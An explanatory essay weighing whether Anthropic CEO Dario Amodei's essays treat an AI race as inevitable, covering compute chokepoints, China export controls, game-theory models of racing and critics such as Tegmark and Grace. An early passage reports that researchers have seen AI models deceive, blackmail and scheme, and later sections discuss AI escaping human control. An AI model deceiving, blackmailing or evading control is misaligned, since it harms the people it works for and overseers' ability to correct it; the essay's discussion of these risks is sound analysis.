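# Do Dario Amodei's essays treat an AI race as inevitable, and does that help to justify it?

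## What do Amodei's essays say about an AI race, and what is he accused of?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. He was previously vice president of research at OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. On his website, he describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Since October 2024 he has published essays there on what AI will do to the world and how governments should respond. He thinks AI could endanger humanity, yet his company is one of the few that build the most advanced systems. Critics who share his fear of catastrophe accuse him of treating a race to build AI as inevitable, and so of helping to justify it.

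The racers are trying to build what Amodei calls powerful AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

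Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Nobody can yet guarantee it. Amodei writes that researchers have already seen AI models deceive, blackmail and scheme, and he compares training a model to growing something rather than building it.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. It needs a lot of compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably as developers add compute and training tasks. If capability depends on compute, whoever controls the supply of chips has some say over who gets powerful AI and when. This is why Amodei is interested in export controls, the US rules that stop companies from selling advanced AI chips and chip-making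 equipment to China.

Racing means developing AI faster than one otherwise would because a rival might develop it first. A company that hurries only because its customers are paying is not racing in this sense, though outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

### The essays in order

- October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei describes what powerful AI could do for medicine, economic growth and peace, and says it might be only a year or two away, or considerably further off. He also raises the possibility that authoritarian governments will use it to watch and repress their citizens.
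- January 2025, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to the performance of American models at lower cost. Amodei argues that this makes export controls more important, and adds, in a passage quoted on the LessWrong page *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that controls are no substitute for building better models than China's.
- April 2025, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the science of looking inside a model to work out what it is computing and why. It bears on speed because Amodei later named it, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, among the kinds of work that slower development would give companies time to do.
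- 26 January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In 20,000 words, by the count of Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Amodei goes through the dangers of powerful AI. He ends by rejecting a general slowdown in favour of a narrower plan: deny China chips, then spend part of the lead this creates on building more carefully.
- June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asks for mandatory testing of frontier models, with government power to block their release. He also wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and withholds them from adversaries. A country three years behind in AI, he suggests, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War.
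- September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on frontier developers to slow the improvement of their models, short of halting it.
- 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation to govern the pace and again rejects a pause. The essay also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training schedule, which Lotz (2026) put in the headline of *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

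Since January 2025, Amodei has consistently argued that democracies must stay ahead of China. His view of how fast AI should be developed has changed, and a fair statement of the accusation against him has to allow for that. Most of the passages that support the accusation date from January 2026, before he asked anyone to slow down.

### The charge, step by step

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, concluded that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing" and rules out doing much else, on the ground that others will go ahead regardless. Laid out as an argument, the reasoning that critics attribute to him has four steps:

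1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it. This is the inevitability claim. Amodei writes that its creation "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and that if one company abstains, others will build it nearly as fast.
2. If democracies do not lead, China will. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of actors who might use powerful AI to seize power. He also fears that whoever leads could pull further away, by using each generation of AI to design the next.
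3. No pause can hold. If every company in the democratic world stopped, Amodei expects authoritarian countries to carry on, and he sees no means of enforcing an agreement on them.
4. So a careful company should build as fast as its rivals.

Amodei asserts the first three in nearly these words. Critics infer the fourth from what Anthropic does as much as from what he writes, though the company has come close to stating it. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its existence "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Being at the frontier is not quite the same as matching everyone's speed, but when the frontier is moving, a company that wants to stay there has little choice but to keep up.

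The first three steps could all be true and the fourth still false, because a careful company that joins a race also adds a competitor to it. The conclusion follows only if such a company's contribution to safety outweighs the harm of making AI arrive sooner. Amodei believes it does because of what he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to set a standard leads others to race as well as to copy the standard. He considers Anthropic's standard badly inadequate, so he thinks its benefits don't justify the added racing. Amodei grants in a footnote that the mechanism still works to some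 extent for a company that is not in the lead, which weakens the case for keeping up at any particular speed.

The first step is also somewhat circular. If each frontier developer believes that the others will build powerful AI whatever it does, each will build it too, and can then point to the others as proof that it was right. The belief would be accurate partly because they all held it.

Critics object to different parts of the argument. Mowshowitz supports export controls, so he does not object to trying to keep China behind, but he thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead anywhere good. Representative Greg Casar of Texas rejects the third step. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz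 quotes at length, objects to how the industry frames the question. He argues that developers should have to show that their project will not destroy the world, and he sees Amodei's essay as another example of the industry demanding definitive proof that it will before changing course.

### Three things "normalize" could mean

Critics often say that Amodei "normalizes" an AI race. That could mean that he describes one, predicts one, or makes one more acceptable, and different evidence is relevant to each.

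If Amodei is describing a race, he is not at fault for describing it accurately, even if the description is unwelcome. Checking its accuracy means asking whether other American companies and China are in fact trying to reach powerful AI first, how long rivals take to match a new frontier model, and whether he has left out signs of restraint that a neutral observer would have included.

Amodei predicts that if some developers hold back, the rest will continue. This can be tested against cases where a company or a state did hold back, by looking at what its competitors did next. The history of other valuable and dangerous technologies is also relevant, as is his record on dated forecasts. In January 2025 he thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, which leaves little time for that forecast to come true. Predictions about human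 conduct can also help to bring about what they predict. Amodei made this point about AI doom in January 2026, when he called the belief that it is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It seems fair to ask whether a belief in an inevitable race might be self-fulfilling too, even if it is not false.

The claim that Amodei's essays make a race more acceptable is about cause and effect, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. Evidence for it would include legislators, recruits, investors or rival executives who defend speed with Amodei's reasons and did not hold those views before they encountered his reasons. A measured change in readers' opinions, compared with those of people who had not read him, would be stronger evidence. It is weak evidence that someone's argument resembles Amodei's. Donald Trump, for example, has cited the risk that China will close the gap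 as an argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. But the shared premise does not show that Trump took it from Amodei, who draws the opposite conclusion about rules.

Readers may also take different messages from the essays. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarized the January 2026 essay as advising democracies to move fast to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. People who want to go faster and people who want limits can each quote the part that supports their view. Any count of Amodei's influence therefore has to include cases where he encouraged restraint. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after the September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed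 support for Amodei's proposal to slow down.

These readings are compatible. A correct description of a race can make people more comfortable with taking part in it, whatever its author intended. Alberto records the view that the September essay was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. That may or may not be true, but an author with money at stake can still be right about what his competitors will do.

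### Amodei's defence

The best case for Amodei begins with the fact that he did not create the conditions he describes. He did not make the recipe for powerful AI simple, start the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, or put trillions of dollars a year within reach of whoever succeeds. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its competitors would go on, and there would be one fewer frontier developer publishing long accounts of its own models' misbehaviour. If Amodei believes all this, keeping it to himself would leave the public with a false picture without slowing anything down.

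Amodei also writes about the race with concern. He says that commercial competition will make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the danger of AI acting on its own goals. He describes a "genuine tension" between building carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian states. In September 2026 he called building the technology too fast "reckless". He lists AI companies, including his own, among the actors who might misuse AI to gain power. His sense of inevitability also has limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, and states that this "is not inevitable". In November he rejected outright the idea that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

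The other half of the defence is that he asks for the restraint he thinks he can get. In January 2026 he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation because there was so much money to be made. Anyone who proposes far more demanding measures has to explain how they would pass when these failed. His requests have grown with the evidence of danger, from laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, to compulsory testing, to limits on the pace of development itself. Anthropic also bears some of the burden of restraint. The filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of them, and the company has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

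This is a serious defence, but much of it depends on the word "achievable". Amodei treats the limits of what governments and companies will accept as facts he has to work within, and some of them surely are. But legislators consult the heads of frontier developers, among others, when they decide what is realistic. When Amodei tells them that nobody can stop this technology, he also helps to determine what they will accept.

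## Is powerful AI bound to be built, whoever abstains?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives three reasons for thinking powerful AI is inevitable: the formula for building it is "incredibly simple", so AI almost emerges by itself from data and computation; rivals would soon replace any company that abstained; and the reward is so great that human civilization will struggle to restrain itself. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

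### Eventually or soon

"Somebody will build powerful AI" can mean that somebody will build it eventually, perhaps late this century, or that somebody will build it within a few years, at about the present speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea of eventual arrival the technological completion conjecture. He suggested that unless scientific and technological effort more or less ceases, people will obtain every important capability that a possible technology could give them, though the conjecture doesn't specify a date. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for people who feared AI but had ruled out slowing it down, Katja Grace (2022) notes that Bostrom himself seems to reject the further idea that cutting funds for a dangerous field is futile.

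The inevitability of powerful AI supports racing now only if it will arrive within a few years. If a company is certain that powerful AI will exist by 2100, it follows that somebody should learn to align it by then, but not that the company should train a bigger model this year. To justify that, the company has to believe that its own restraint would barely delay powerful AI. How short the delay must be for Amodei's argument to work depends on what people could do with the time. If rivals will finish in two years, an extra six months helps little when alignment research needs five years, but gives researchers enough time when it needs two and a half.

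Grace complains that people who worry about AI tend to skip this calculation and treat stalling AI as worthless if they can't do it forever. She replies that one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and people need to use only a small fraction of them well. Relations between governments change from year to year, and public opinion can turn in weeks, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. Amodei can hardly disagree that a few years matter, since his plan in January 2026 was to hold autocracies back "for a few years" and use the time.

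He is also less sure of the date than of the outcome. Early in the same essay he allows that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, and that the exponential trend may not continue. So he is most confident that powerful AI will be built eventually, and this kind of inevitability gives the least support to hurrying.

### A simple recipe and millions of chips

There is good evidence that the recipe for powerful AI is simple. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes the same ingredients producing one advance after another. In 2012 a neural network beat its competitors at the ImageNet image-recognition test because its makers used more data and compute than anyone had before. Compute later let AlphaGo play the equivalent of thousands of years of Go, and it beat the best human player. OpenAI then experimented with increasing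 amounts of compute, and its first GPT models followed.

The case for inevitability is much harder to extend back to the transistor, which engineers at Bell Labs first built in 1947, 65 years before the ImageNet result. Even if the transistor made powerful AI inevitable, that wouldn't tell us whether it will arrive in 2027 or 2067. Amodei suggests the control of fire as an alternative starting point, which would tell us even less about the timing. Clark's memories are also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI emerges spontaneously. He recalls walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei and feeling that they could see around a corner that others didn't know was there. If he is right, a small group saw a path to powerful AI early and chose to take it.

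A year before he wrote that AI can almost emerge spontaneously, Amodei estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting that many chips, and that the controls could work because smuggling is harder at that scale. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but $100 billion is hard to hide, and a million chips may be physically difficult to move. He still thought the controls could work in January 2026. In a footnote to the essay that calls AI's creation probably inevitable, he writes that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work".

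The two positions are partly compatible, because a simple method can require scarce inputs. But then AI emerges only where somebody has assembled those inputs, and a few suppliers help decide who can. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Governments can restrict whom these firms sell to. American developers depend on the same few suppliers, so governments could in principle use such restrictions to slow them as well as China. Neither physics nor the supply chain rules this out, so whether governments would do it is a political question.

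The best reply on Amodei's behalf is that a chokepoint delays a rival without stopping it. His own numbers can be used to estimate for how long. Each year, better methods and better hardware reduce the cost of training a model of a given quality. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of g every year, a rival with k times too few chips must wait about

t = log k / log g

years before its chips are enough. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. Against a requirement of one million, k is 20. He guessed that g was about 4, which gives a wait of roughly 2.2 years. His team's estimate from 2020, which covered improved algorithms alone, was 1.68, which gives 5.8 years.

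Both figures are rough. Part of the factor of 4 comes from better hardware, which export controls would withhold, so the wait could be longer than two years. Amodei thinks algorithmic progress has sped up a lot since 2020, so it could be shorter than six. The rival would keep acquiring chips in the meantime, but it would have fewer for the experiments researchers use to find improvements. Even so, the wait would probably last years. The reply therefore preserves the claim that powerful AI will come eventually, but it also implies that whoever controls the chips can move the date by years, and an argument for racing now depends on that date.

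### Would others build it nearly as fast?

Like the heads of AI companies, Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the replacement argument, that others will build powerful AI if we don't, though he has warned for two decades that AI is likely to kill everyone. In passages that Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later, though he put a question mark after the one-year figure. He expected five others to have the capability two years after the leader gained it. Amodei concludes from the replacement argument that careful companies should take part, whereas Yudkowsky concludes that restraint by a few companies only buys time, and that removing the deadline would require severe halts to hardware and software progress worldwide.

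The speed at which companies copy one another supports both of them. Amodei judged that the model DeepSeek released in December 2024 was close to American models seven to ten months older. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before it answers, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had essentially replicated the approach. Amodei warned that this was temporary, because the new training method was still cheap and he expected fewer companies to keep up as the cost rose. But he was certain that several American companies would have the millions of chips they needed. The replacement argument therefore looks strong within the United States, since if any one of the leading companies stopped, the rest would still have the chips, the methods and the money.

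However, these gaps show how fast people can copy something they have seen work, not how long they would have taken with nobody ahead of them. Anthropic itself has been a follower. Daily Sabah reports that in late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. Without OpenAI's example, he might have done so later or spent the money on something else.

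The launch of ChatGPT is the best-documented case of one developer changing another's pace. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Daily Sabah carried a detailed account from four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI already had staff working on a "super-assistant", and its executives had considered launching a chat product alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. He told employees to get one ready as fast as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

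Anthropic's existence seems to have brought ChatGPT's launch forward by three or four months. That estimate comes from anonymous sources and covers only the release of one chatbot, not the training of a more capable model. The effect on the wider field could have been larger, because ChatGPT drew millions of users and led other technology companies to abandon their plans. Without Anthropic, though, the same boom might simply have begun the following spring. It is also hard to say how much Anthropic added to the field overall, since its founders brought their skills from OpenAI.

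Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and, by its own account, held it back to do safety research. Within a year OpenAI had released a chatbot anyway, which Amodei could cite as evidence that when one company abstains, another goes ahead. But OpenAI hurried because of a rumour that Anthropic was about to compete. A company with an unreleased model still puts pressure on its rivals, so the episode doesn't show what happens when a developer truly stays out. More recently, each company has put pressure on the other. After Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool in late 2025, OpenAI moved more resources into its own. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, said people now bet that a release by either company will soon bring one from the other.

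The evidence suggests that in 2026 one developer's withdrawal would shift the arrival of powerful AI by months rather than years. That may not have been true in 2019. If Clark is right that he and his colleagues saw something others had missed, their decision to pursue it could have mattered much more then, when fewer people were ready to replace them.

Even if each company's exit would cause only a small delay, the exit of all of them could cause a large one. Suppose each of five companies correctly calculates that its own exit would delay powerful AI by three months. If one left, the others could hire its researchers and serve its customers, but if all five left, nobody would be there to do so, and the delay could be far longer than fifteen months. The replacement argument therefore works for one company deciding alone, but it doesn't count against a law that binds them all. Against such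 a law, Amodei needs his separate argument that authoritarian countries would keep going.

Even a company that is sure its rival will race may do better not to race. Grace built a simple model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival puts all its effort into capabilities but gets half the benefit of your safety work. You start with an even chance of winning, which falls to zero if you put all your effort into safety. In the model, that is still your best choice, because a rival that wins with half the benefit of your safety work is less dangerous than you would be if you won without doing any.

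Grace makes only modest claims for the model, and the choice it favors depends on parameters that nobody knows. If safety work is more useful at the frontier, as Anthropic is betting, a developer who gave up on capabilities would have less useful safety work to share. Grace lists this argument among those she finds plausible but unproven. Her example does show that "my rival will build it anyway" does not by itself justify building it too.

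### Can people restrain a technology this valuable?

Amodei calls AI a "glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, and describes the difficulty of restraining it as a trap. Grace thinks people exaggerate the pull of prizes in general. She lists technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic modification of food. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US medicines regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. A valuable technology can also be delayed without anyone objecting to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

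She offers the list as her own guesses about economic value, and many of the items are weak comparisons for AI. A vaccine that saves half a million lives is enormously valuable to humanity, but its maker wouldn't necessarily earn trillions. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas instead. A better comparison would be a technology that gives its owner an advantage over everyone who abstains.

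**Editing human embryos.** Grace cites the genetic manipulation of humans as something she thinks could make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it. They held back without needing an explicit agreement. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison. The example supports the case for restraint in two ways. Countries with very different governments arrived at similar rules, including China, which many people in the AI debate assume will always defect. They also held back even though embryo editing is far easier to hide than a data centre full of chips. But a state that edited embryos would wait a generation for the benefit, and no large industry was earning money from it when governments objected. AI companies already have large revenues, and a better model can bring benefits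 within months.

Restraint did not prevent the atomic bomb. In early 1939, soon after German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilárd asked colleagues abroad not to publish results that could help Germany make a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Physicists later kept more of their work secret, partly by sending papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery while asking the editors to delay publication, as Grace describes. By then the American and British governments feared that Germany would get a bomb first, though the German programme never came close. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

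AI resembles the atomic bomb more than embryo editing, because governments expect a quick advantage from it and each suspects the others of pursuing it. That counts in Amodei's favour. But the bomb is a poor example of a technology that others build nearly as fast. Making the first bombs took one of the largest industrial projects of the war. The Soviet Union needed four more years, even with help from spies, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Once again, the need for scarce materials and enormous plants slowed the technology's spread, even though its basic principle was widely understood.

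Two cases, or even ten, may not settle whether powerful AI is bound to be built eventually, because it is hard to think of evidence that would change a determined person's mind. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the main debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, and this dispute fits that description. Disagreements about speed are easier to resolve, because people can count chips and months. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely settled the future already. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, whose title compares this view to the religious doctrine of predestination, argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first, for instance by putting protective ones ahead of dangerous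 ones. Amodei is not a determinist of Mechanize's kind, since he thinks democracies can slow autocracies down.

Some readers accepted most of Grace's points but still opposed slowing down. They worried that chips and ideas would build up during a slowdown and that progress would jump when it ended, leaving everyone less time to react. Grace had considered a version of this and thought it could go either way. The objection applies to a badly designed slowdown, and would be weaker against one that also limited the supply of chips.

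Amodei faults those who think AI will inevitably seek power for mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. His own argument that a glittering prize defeats restraint also relies on high-level incentives. It has some support, because American policymakers had largely rejected even the mild measures he proposed. But a few years of one country's politics are limited evidence of what civilization can do.

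The value of the prize depends, besides, on how likely it is to kill the winner. Grace illustrates this with a game. Two players can build AI or abstain. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case both lose 10. If p is the probability of destruction when anyone builds, the expected payoffs to one player are these:

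| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player abstains | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If p is below 45%, building is always the better move, and the game is an ordinary arms race. Above 90%, building is never better. In between, each player should do whatever the other does. Grace works through the case of p = 50% and stresses that she made the numbers up. One reason to change them is that losing everything is surely far worse than losing to a rival. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, each player should copy the other whenever p is between about 8% and 90%. For most of the risks that people seriously discuss, a player's best move then depends on what it believes its rival will do.

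The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which is doubtful if competition makes both builders hurry. Suppose the risk of destruction is 20% when one player builds, and destruction means a loss of 100 units. If a second builder raises the risk above 27%, a player does better to abstain even if the rival is certain to build.

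## Does the China argument for staying ahead hold up?

In his essays, Amodei presents China as the rival that American law can't bind. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that Western AI companies can coordinate because a government can put them all under the same rules. He saw only "Hobbesian international anarchy" between the United States and China. So a reader who thinks American developers could slow down together still has to decide what to do about China. Amodei made his case for staying ahead of China most directly in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

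### Cheaper training and two possible worlds

When DeepSeek released its models, some people concluded that AI had become cheap and that chips mattered less. Amodei replied that cheaper training leads companies to spend more. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Engineers then find a trick that halves the cost. The company could now train the 40% model for $5 million and save the rest, but smarter models are so valuable that the company keeps its budget and trains a better one. Amodei thought DeepSeek was at best keeping up with the usual fall in costs. He found it significant that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected savings.

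Amodei expected spending to keep rising until somebody built powerful AI, probably in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have enough chips to build it. If China had enough too, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides. He didn't expect the balance to last, because China could devote more talent, money and attention to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China lacked the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI. They might then use their AI systems to build smarter ones and turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He thought export controls would largely determine which world came about.

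The point about spending is the strongest part of the argument. It fits how AI companies behave, and it shows that DeepSeek's efficiency was no reason to lift the controls. Amodei is more tentative about the rest. He says it is unclear whether a unipolar world would last, and he describes a durable advantage only as a "possibility". The argument also depends on powerful AI arriving early. He told ChinaTalk that China's chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but that this was almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI takes until 2040, chip controls imposed now will not produce a unipolar world.

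The essay never mentions alignment. The only danger it discusses is that the wrong country will have powerful AI, and it doesn't consider whether the right country could control what it had built. Amodei had written about that risk elsewhere, and this was a short piece on trade policy. But someone who read nothing else by him would not learn about that risk, or that export controls might allow the United States to develop AI more slowly. He insisted that the controls were no way to "duck the competition".

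In the interview, Amodei gave the reasoning that the essay left out. If the two countries were neck and neck, he said, both would find it rational to keep pushing, and opponents of American safety laws would argue that China would jump ahead. He called that argument "absolutely correct". With a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. A country can gain a lead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, and he favoured export controls because acceleration leaves less time for care. He still thought "some amount of acceleration" would be necessary. So in early 2025 his China argument supported both a safety buffer and more speed, and he gave no rule for how much of each.

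### From entente to coalition

Amodei set out the plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and called it an "entente". *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) quotes the passage at length. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips, "scaling quickly" and denying chips to adversaries. It would combine the threat of military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits, much as Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s, offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to stop competing. Amodei hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

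In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei develops the entente into a more detailed coalition. He imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to weapons research and so on. Coalition members would defend one another against such a country, coordinate their rules on dangerous models, and help one another if AI caused unemployment. Each would keep its sovereignty but have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Democracies would start the coalition and then admit less like-minded countries that met its standards until, ideally, the whole world had joined. If that failed, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes.

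In the new version, Amodei no longer lists scaling quickly among the goals, and he writes far more about common safety standards. He also offers a rival a way to stop competing without being defeated, if it can accept the terms. That would be hard for Beijing, because the Communist Party would have to give up kinds of surveillance and control that it may consider essential to its survival. Amodei has good reasons to insist on this condition, but it means that hoping every country will join is partly hoping that China will be governed differently.

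Amodei seems aware of the problem. He told ChinaTalk that his whole view would be different if China had become more liberal, and that he objected to authoritarian government, not to Chinese people. He said the plan could not simply be to "crush our adversaries", which he doubted would work. He wanted the United States to use its lead, which he thought could be two years at most, to negotiate some form of international governance from a position of strength. In the meantime, American companies could rent AI to Chinese users for drug development or energy research while blocking requests for help with weapons.

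### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark, whose research group at MIT works on AI safety, thinks the entente would defeat its own purpose. He argues in *The Hopium Wars* that if the West pursues it, China is virtually certain to do the same, and both sides will cut corners. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because he thinks both sides lose if either one builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as a human. He reasons that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

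Tegmark supports this by criticizing current methods, most of which, he says, train a model not to say bad things and do little about its underlying goals. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He doesn't believe companies that claim to have a plan but want to hide it from competitors. A company that loses the race is much better off if the winner's AI is under control, so it would gain by sharing its plan. The United States reasoned like this during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Amodei agrees at least in part, since he told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

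Tegmark's conclusion depends on how likely the first AGI is to escape control. If it is nearly certain to escape, it hardly matters who builds it. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will find a way to control AGI in time if companies keep scaling, but this is a judgement based on his knowledge of the field, and other experts disagree. Amodei takes the danger seriously but expects developers can probably manage it. If he is right, someone can win the race, and it matters a great deal who does.

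One reader who commented on Tegmark's post thought the crux was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that he considers permanent authoritarianism 50–75% likely if nobody intervenes. The second range is only a guess at what Amodei thinks, but the comparison is useful. Suppose that racing adds *a* to the probability of losing control and takes *b* off the probability of permanent authoritarianism, and that losing control would be *w* times as bad. Then racing is worthwhile only if

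b > w × a.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing raises the probability of losing control of AI from 10% to 20% and cuts the probability of permanent authoritarianism from 60% to 30%. Racing is then worthwhile only if losing control is less than three times as bad as permanent authoritarianism. If losing control means human extinction, many people would say it is far more than three times as bad, since people living under a tyranny might still overthrow it, and their descendants would exist. To defend racing, Amodei would have to show that it adds very little to the danger of losing control, or that it greatly reduces the danger of autocracy. He gives reasons to fear autocracy, but he doesn't estimate how much the danger would fall if American development were faster.

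Tegmark would rather have countries develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, as fast as they can, and hold back AGI until its developers can give quantitative evidence that it is safe. He notes that jet engines must have a failure rate below 0.0001% an hour, and nuclear reactors a meltdown risk below 0.0001% a year. He thinks this could begin without a treaty. In a later comment, he argued that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting its own companies build something that would disempower it. Each would therefore restrain its own companies out of self-interest, and then both would have a reason to restrain everyone else's.

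This avoids the problem of trust, because neither government has to give up anything it should want. But it works only if both governments believe that AGI would escape their control. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that the arguments were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers give up the technology or pause it. He said that people who wanted a pause should make developing better evidence their "number one task", and acknowledged that truly compelling evidence could change things. So he and Tegmark may disagree more about how convincing the case already is than about what governments would do if convinced. By June 2026 Amodei was calling the evidence of AI's risks "undeniable". He mainly meant cyberattacks, but he thought that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind.

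### The Manhattan trap

Tegmark's opponents can reject his pessimism about alignment. Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) doesn't depend on that pessimism, because it starts from two of the racers' own premises. The first is that artificial superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They cite Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" as an example of this view. The second is that governments act rationally to protect their own survival and know what superintelligence could do. They argue that if both premises are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

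Trying to stay ahead could start a war. A decisive advantage would have to include a way to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise the losing state could still threaten to retaliate. China and Russia would therefore have good reason to stop an American project before it was finished, with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't know that superintelligence matters, didn't know about the project, or held off because they expected to win. In the first case, the United States would have nobody to race against. The second would be difficult to achieve because data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide. In the third, the race would be too close for either side to slow down and work on safety. China could also erase the American lead by stealing the models, and preventing theft would give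 it more reason to attack.

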